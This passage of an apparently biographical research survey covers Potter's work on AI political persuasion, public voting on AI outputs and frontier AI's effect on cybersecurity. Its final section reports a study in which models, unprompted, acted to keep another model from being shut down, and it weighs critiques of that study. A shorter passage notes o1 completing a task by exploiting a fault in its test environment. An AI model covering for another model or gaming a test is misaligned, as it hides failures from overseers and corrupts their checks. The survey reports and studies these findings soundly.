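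The instructions in *Hidden Persuaders* fall between these two conditions, since they required opinions but not persuasion. *Hidden Persuaders* also measured support for a candidate, while the other study measured support for a policy. Both results could therefore be correct. But Potter's experiment is better evidence about models that volunteer opinions on candidates than about everyday use of chatbots.

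The evidence for deliberate persuasion is much stronger. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested models that argued for particular candidates in three countries. One of its two corresponding authors, David Rand, a computational social scientist at MIT, has also written with Potter. Science News reported in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the models moved supporters of both Trump and Kamala Harris towards the opposing candidate when arguing for that candidate. The influence therefore doesn't depend on the models' own lean towards Democrats. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, though, and Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that the effects might differ in a real campaign.

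Researchers have also studied what makes a model persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared different models, eight persuasion strategies, and messages with and without personal data. According to Science News, the most persuasive models in that research supplied the most information, but also the most misinformation.

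*Hidden Persuaders* had measured only stated preferences, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour after conversations averaging seven minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found, across four experiments with 6,923 people, that AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders who had strong incentives to succeed.

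### Whether AI should be neutral

Potter set out her wider views in *LLMs' Potential Influences on Our Democracy* (2025), an essay for the blog track of ICLR, another machine learning conference. She wrote it with Rand, Song and the computer scientist Yejin Choi. They considered both the dangers and the possible benefits of AI's political influence. They warned that a shift seen in an experiment might not change how people vote, and called for extensive field experiments because they knew of none on this question. They also wrote that the models in *Hidden Persuaders* had simply answered and commented on questions about policy. This description omits that the models were required to give opinions.

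Potter, Rand and colleagues didn't regard all influence as harmful. They pointed to experiments in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, helped people with opposing views find common ground and improved the quality of political discussion. They wanted researchers to work out what makes such influence helpful or harmful.

They also questioned whether developers should aim for political neutrality. People on opposite sides rarely agree on what counts as neutral, and balance can conflict with accuracy. For example, a model that gave equal weight to arguments for and against human-caused climate change would misrepresent the scientific consensus. Training a model to be truthful might therefore make it appear more liberal on some issues.

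However, accuracy can't easily explain everything Potter's team found. A model that refuses to discuss one candidate's failures twice as often as the other's is withholding information, whatever the facts are. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that persuasive models can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when told to remain truthful.

Another possibility was to build models that represent a range of views, but the essay raised difficulties with this too. Models that matched the population's views could amplify popular but harmful opinions, and people who chose a model that agreed with them might become more entrenched. Some participants in *Hidden Persuaders* had asked for models with a definite point of view.

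If developers choose neutrality, they may be able to adjust a model without retraining it. Potter and colleagues altered the internal activity of two Llama 3.1 models while they produced answers. Before the change, the smaller model refused to list positive effects of Trump's immigration enforcement. Afterward, it listed both positive and negative effects. The team published only a few such examples and left a fuller comparison, including whether the models lost any ability, to later work.

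### Letting the public vote

Potter had also worked on who should make these choices. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) asked journalists and members of the public how AI should interpret political video. Tanusree Sharma led both this study and the earlier one on DAOs.

The team interviewed ten journalists and media specialists and showed them an AI summary of a US presidential debate. The interviewees found the summary accurate but flat, because it missed the tone, the personal attacks and the story of the exchange. The researchers then recruited 114 US residents to consider GPT-4's account of a six-minute clip from a 2020 debate. Participants discussed the account with an AI model and with one another on a platform called Inclusive.AI, then voted on how to improve such accounts.

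The experiment compared weighted voting, in which a person's influence grows in proportion to the tokens they spend, with quadratic voting, in which it grows with the square root of the tokens spent. Under quadratic voting, four tokens buy two votes and 100 tokens buy ten. In some groups everyone had the same number of tokens, and in others a fifth of the participants held 80% of the tokens.

| Average share of each person's tokens | Quadratic, equal | Quadratic, unequal | Weighted, equal | Weighted, unequal |
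|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide more specific facts | 43% | 33% | 39% | 40% |
| Analyse speakers' emotions | 26% | 31% | 29% | 24% |
| Add a way for users to give feedback | 15% | 22% | 19% | 19% |
| Keep the current model | 8% | 12% | 12% | 14% |

Sharma and colleagues concluded that the voting method significantly influenced outcomes. But participants ranked the four options in the same order under every arrangement, and the clearest differences were in how they judged the process. People with equal voting power were more likely to see the process as politically equal, but average satisfaction was highest, at 4.17 out of 5, in the group that combined quadratic voting with unequal power.

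The paper also contrasts experts, who cared about emotion and narrative, with a public that wanted facts and clarity, but the difference is less sharp than that because analysing emotions was the public's second choice. The journalists, whom the team found through personal contacts, did not take part in the vote. About half of the public participants were Democrats and 22% were Republicans, so their preferences may not represent those of the country.

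The team suggested giving chatbots such as ChatGPT a button that would let users challenge an answer, discuss it and vote on changes. If such a system were open to anyone and used quadratic voting, one person could gain votes by spreading tokens over many accounts, a problem Potter had identified in blockchains in 2019. Some participants also doubted whether AI companies would act on the result. The researchers proposed government guidelines and audits to make sure they did.

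## Frontier AI, cybersecurity and the behaviour of AI agents

In April 2025, Potter returned to computer security, the field she had started in at KAIST. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, which she wrote with Wenbo Guo, Dawn Song and other colleagues, examines whether frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, will help attackers or defenders more. It also covers AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps using software tools. Most of the paper reviews other people's research, but its latest version also reports tests of widely used agent systems and a survey of AI and security specialists.

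### Marginal risk

The team judged AI by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing tools make possible. AI adds risk to email fraud, for example, if it makes the fraud cheaper, more convincing or more common. An AI-written fraudulent email isn't evidence of added risk on its own, because criminals sent such emails long before chatbots existed. To measure marginal risk, Potter and her co-authors wanted researchers to compare AI with the tools attackers already have, and to test people using AI as an assistant as well as AI working alone.

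They distinguished attacks that AI strengthens from new weaknesses in systems that contain AI. For the attacks, they used a standard model that divides an intrusion into seven steps, from gathering information about the target to gaining entry, keeping control and reaching the goal. They listed as an open question whether AI help with one step adds much risk if the attacker still needs an expert for the others.

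AI had made the most progress in the first two steps, gathering information and preparing the attack. There was little evidence on the later steps, partly because many tests asked a model to write about an attack instead of carrying it out, then had another model grade the answer. In the better tests, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could exploit software flaws about as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity. Claude sometimes reached the level of a working practitioner, but the models rarely solved problems meant for experts. In one test of complete attacks, Claude refused most requests, while GPT-4o cooperated but seldom succeeded.

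The team found much more real-world harm from attacks that deceive people. In Hong Kong, criminals used a fake video of a chief financial officer to steal $25 million. Studies from 2023 and mid-2024 had found AI-written phishing messages less effective than those written by people, but newer research found that fully automated messages could match those by human experts.

The paper also cites a 135% rise in social engineering (attacks that manipulate people) after ChatGPT came into wide use. That figure is weak evidence of marginal risk, because it doesn't show how many attacks would have happened without AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) noted that a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI assistance or better detection, and assessed that AI had so far mainly made existing methods faster or larger in scale.

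New weaknesses arise in hybrid systems, the team's term for systems that connect an AI model to ordinary software such as a database or a web server. An attacker may reach the model through the other software, or the other software through the model. Testing the model alone can therefore miss a danger in the whole system. Most defences protected only the model, and the team found none that could prove a complete hybrid system safe.

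### How far AI had helped defenders

Potter and her co-authors also divided defence into stages, and found that AI was least developed in the last ones:

| Stage of defence | What AI had achieved by 2025 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for flaws | Found some real flaws and modestly improved existing testing tools | The best models scored only about 30% on a demanding test |
| Detecting attacks | Scored highly on existing tests | Tests contained duplicated data and wrong labels |
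| Investigating flaws and attacks | Helped to trace causes in early research | No public test covered the search for root causes |
| Writing repairs | Fixed more than 55% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard software test | The test focused on problems unrelated to security |
| Installing repairs | No specific research | The work was slow and largely manual |

The 30% is an F1 score, which falls when a model misses flaws or raises false alarms. The last stage matters because a repair protects nobody until someone installs it. Hospital systems took 471 days on average to install repairs, since they had to check that a repair worked and didn't interfere with other software.

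The team's own tests supported the same conclusion. Agents had trouble adjusting their plans as they worked and using specialised security tools, two skills the team considered particularly important for defence.

### Why attackers would gain first

Potter and her co-authors concluded that frontier AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term, but that the balance might gradually shift. One reason is that many abilities serve both sides. A model that finds flaws for a company to repair can also find them for someone who wants to break in. The team called such pairs of uses equivalence classes. Since these shared abilities help both sides, the attackers' expected advantage depends on differences in what each side needs from the technology.

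Attackers can tolerate failure because a tool that works once in a hundred attempts may still be valuable if they can try it on thousands of systems. A detector that misses one attack in a hundred, however, may leave its owner exposed, and false alarms interrupt normal work. Defenders therefore need reliable and understandable tools, while attackers mostly need cheap ones that work at scale. Attackers can also use a new method at once, but defenders must test and install each repair.

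The team also made an economic argument similar to Potter's work on mining pools. Attackers act when they expect to earn more than they spend, and defenders buy protection when it is worth its cost. If AI makes attacks cheaper and effective protection more expensive, organisations with small budgets may give up some defences, which makes attacking them even more profitable.

The team also offered a more speculative hypothesis and asked researchers to test it. AI models' answers vary by chance, so attackers and defenders who search the same program may find different flaws. Defenders could then repair many flaws and still miss the ones attackers use.

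Several developments could eventually shift the advantage to defenders. Developers might give them new models first. Companies could use AI to find and repair flaws until the remaining ones became too expensive to look for. AI could also reduce the work needed for formal verification, which proves mathematically that software has a stated property. Specialists spent tens of years of combined labour proving one operating-system core, seL4, correct. Large organisations would benefit before small ones because they have more computing power and expertise. The forecast depends on how quickly defenders gain access to AI and repair their systems, and on how capable the models become.

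The specialists surveyed by the team also thought AI favoured attackers, with the gap narrowing over time. Later surveys and reviews mostly agree. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 57% of respondents expected AI to tilt the near-term balance towards attackers, although 81% thought all defensive capabilities were very likely to improve. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the National Academies also expect attackers to benefit in the near term. These are informed judgements, but they don't measure what happens when defenders get a strong model.

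### Advice to developers and defenders

The team's first recommendation was better measurement, using tests that cover every stage of an attack, run in realistic systems and change as threats change. People would still have to check the tests, because a badly built one can mislead. Some tasks in an existing test were impossible to solve, and o1 once completed a task by exploiting a fault in the test's environment.

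For defenders, they recommended combining AI with established methods. For example, a model could suggest a repair, and other software could check that it removes the flaw without breaking the program. In detection, AI could group large numbers of alerts so that analysts need to examine only representative cases. They also wanted more work on moving old programs into languages that prevent common memory errors, and on automating the slow process of installing repairs.

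Builders of hybrid systems should limit what each component may do, keep the developer's instructions separate from the user's text, and monitor both the model and the software around it. Researchers might prove such a system safe by verifying its parts separately and combining the results, but the authors acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to do this for a large AI model.

They asked AI developers to test each model's ability to carry out attacks before release and to publish detailed results. Those tests should go beyond hacking puzzles and involve security professionals working in realistic conditions. Developers could share some information with the public and more with trusted outsiders or governments. They should also assess the risks before publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can run the model once its weights are public.

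Another proposal was to let established defenders use frontier models before attackers can. This would give defenders a temporary advantage, even though the same capabilities can be used for both defence and attack. Someone would have to decide who counts as an established defender, and the team did not claim to have solved that problem.

To protect ordinary users, the authors also recommended security training that adapts to each person and warnings that appear when someone is dealing with a likely scam. They cautioned that too many warnings would tire people and that education alone would not be enough.

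### A test of early access

In April 2026, Anthropic tried something close to the team's early-access proposal. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong security skills. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used public records of software flaws to compare firms in the programme with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which could not join.

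Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the excluded firms. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms.

The fall in the share of disclosed flaws exploited doesn't show that attacks became rarer. Mosk found no change in the number exploited, and doubling the number of disclosed flaws would halve the share even if that number stayed the same. The result is good evidence that the additional disclosures didn't help attackers, and it is consistent with the team's hypothesis that defenders and attackers find different flaws.

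Even so, the study weakens the forecast that attackers would have an early advantage, at least where defenders get a much stronger model first. Potter and her co-authors had expected priority access to help defenders in the long term, but some of the benefits appeared about a year after the paper. The models had also improved quickly. Mosk reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises set by the UK's AI Security Institute, whereas no model could solve any a year earlier.

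However, the firms were among the best-resourced defenders in the world, so their results are weak evidence of how a hospital or a small company would fare. Mosk could see when a firm released a fix but not when its customers installed it, the stage described as slowest in the 2025 paper. Anthropic also chose the participants, and the comparison firms followed different disclosure rules. A second comparison, with large firms outside China, supports the main findings but ends before the programme expanded in June.

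The programme's effects also depended on who counted as a defender. Independent researchers, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to companies, did not get the model. After the launch, those who had worked only on the participating firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other firms' software. They stayed in the market, and their move may have helped companies outside the programme. Firms in China and Russia had no access to the model, and Mosk warns of a growing gap in software security between countries.

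### The dispute over peer preservation

Potter had been interested in how AI models behave towards one another since her 2024 study of agents in conversation. She wrote *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper for ICML 2026, with Nicholas Crispino, Vincent Siu, Chenguang Wang and Song. They reported that models sometimes acted without being asked to keep another model from being shut down. News reports presented Song as the study's leader, but researchers who cite it list Potter first.

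Song saw a practical danger because companies increasingly use one AI model to check another. If the checking model protects the one it is supposed to assess, people may not learn about a failure. This concern applies even if the model feels no loyalty and wants nothing, as long as the behaviour also occurs outside the laboratory.

Much of the criticism was about people describing the result in human-like terms. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute said instead that models were "just doing weird things" that researchers should try to understand better. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai said the result did not surprise him, because models learn from human writing and people tend to protect one another. On this view, a model may reproduce this human pattern without caring what happens to the other model.

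Potter replied on X that people had misunderstood the work. "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation," she wrote. She explained that "peer-preservation" describes the outcome, not an inner motive. This distinction is reasonable because researchers can measure how often a model protects another without knowing why.

The paper's wording, as well as careless reading, contributed to the misunderstanding. Its abstract calls peer preservation a goal that models "pursue", and its summary for general readers describes one AI working to protect another. Computer scientists often use "goal" for whatever a system's behaviour tends to bring about, but most readers will take it to mean an intention. The press went further. Fortune's headline, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), attributes a deliberate plan to the models, which is the claim Potter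 denied making.

Other critics objected that the models might have recognised the set-up as artificial and responded to what it seemed to call for. Anthropic has found that its models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. Song told Fortune that the prompt did not mention peer preservation, and that the models learned about their relationship with the other model from documents they read during the task. That rules out a direct instruction but not an indirect cue, because the researchers had supplied the documents and chosen their contents.

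An outside replication with five of the models found an effect in the same direction, and a further experiment found that models similarly protected human colleagues who might lose their jobs. The second result is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems and fits Dickerson's explanation better. The replication can't settle the objection to the set-up because it used the same set-up. Its samples were also too small to confirm the size of the effect, and the researchers thanked Potter for her advice.

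Neither side has established why the models behaved as they did. Potter's narrower claim, that the behaviour occurs under these conditions, has held up better than the idea that AI systems conspire together. That claim does not cover how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and Axios noted that most examples of AI scheming had come from laboratory experiments.

### Her present post

In its report on the dispute in April 2026, Axios called Potter a Berkeley research scientist, which is her latest confirmed post. The date she went from postdoctoral researcher to research scientist is unconfirmed, as is her planned move to the AI industry.
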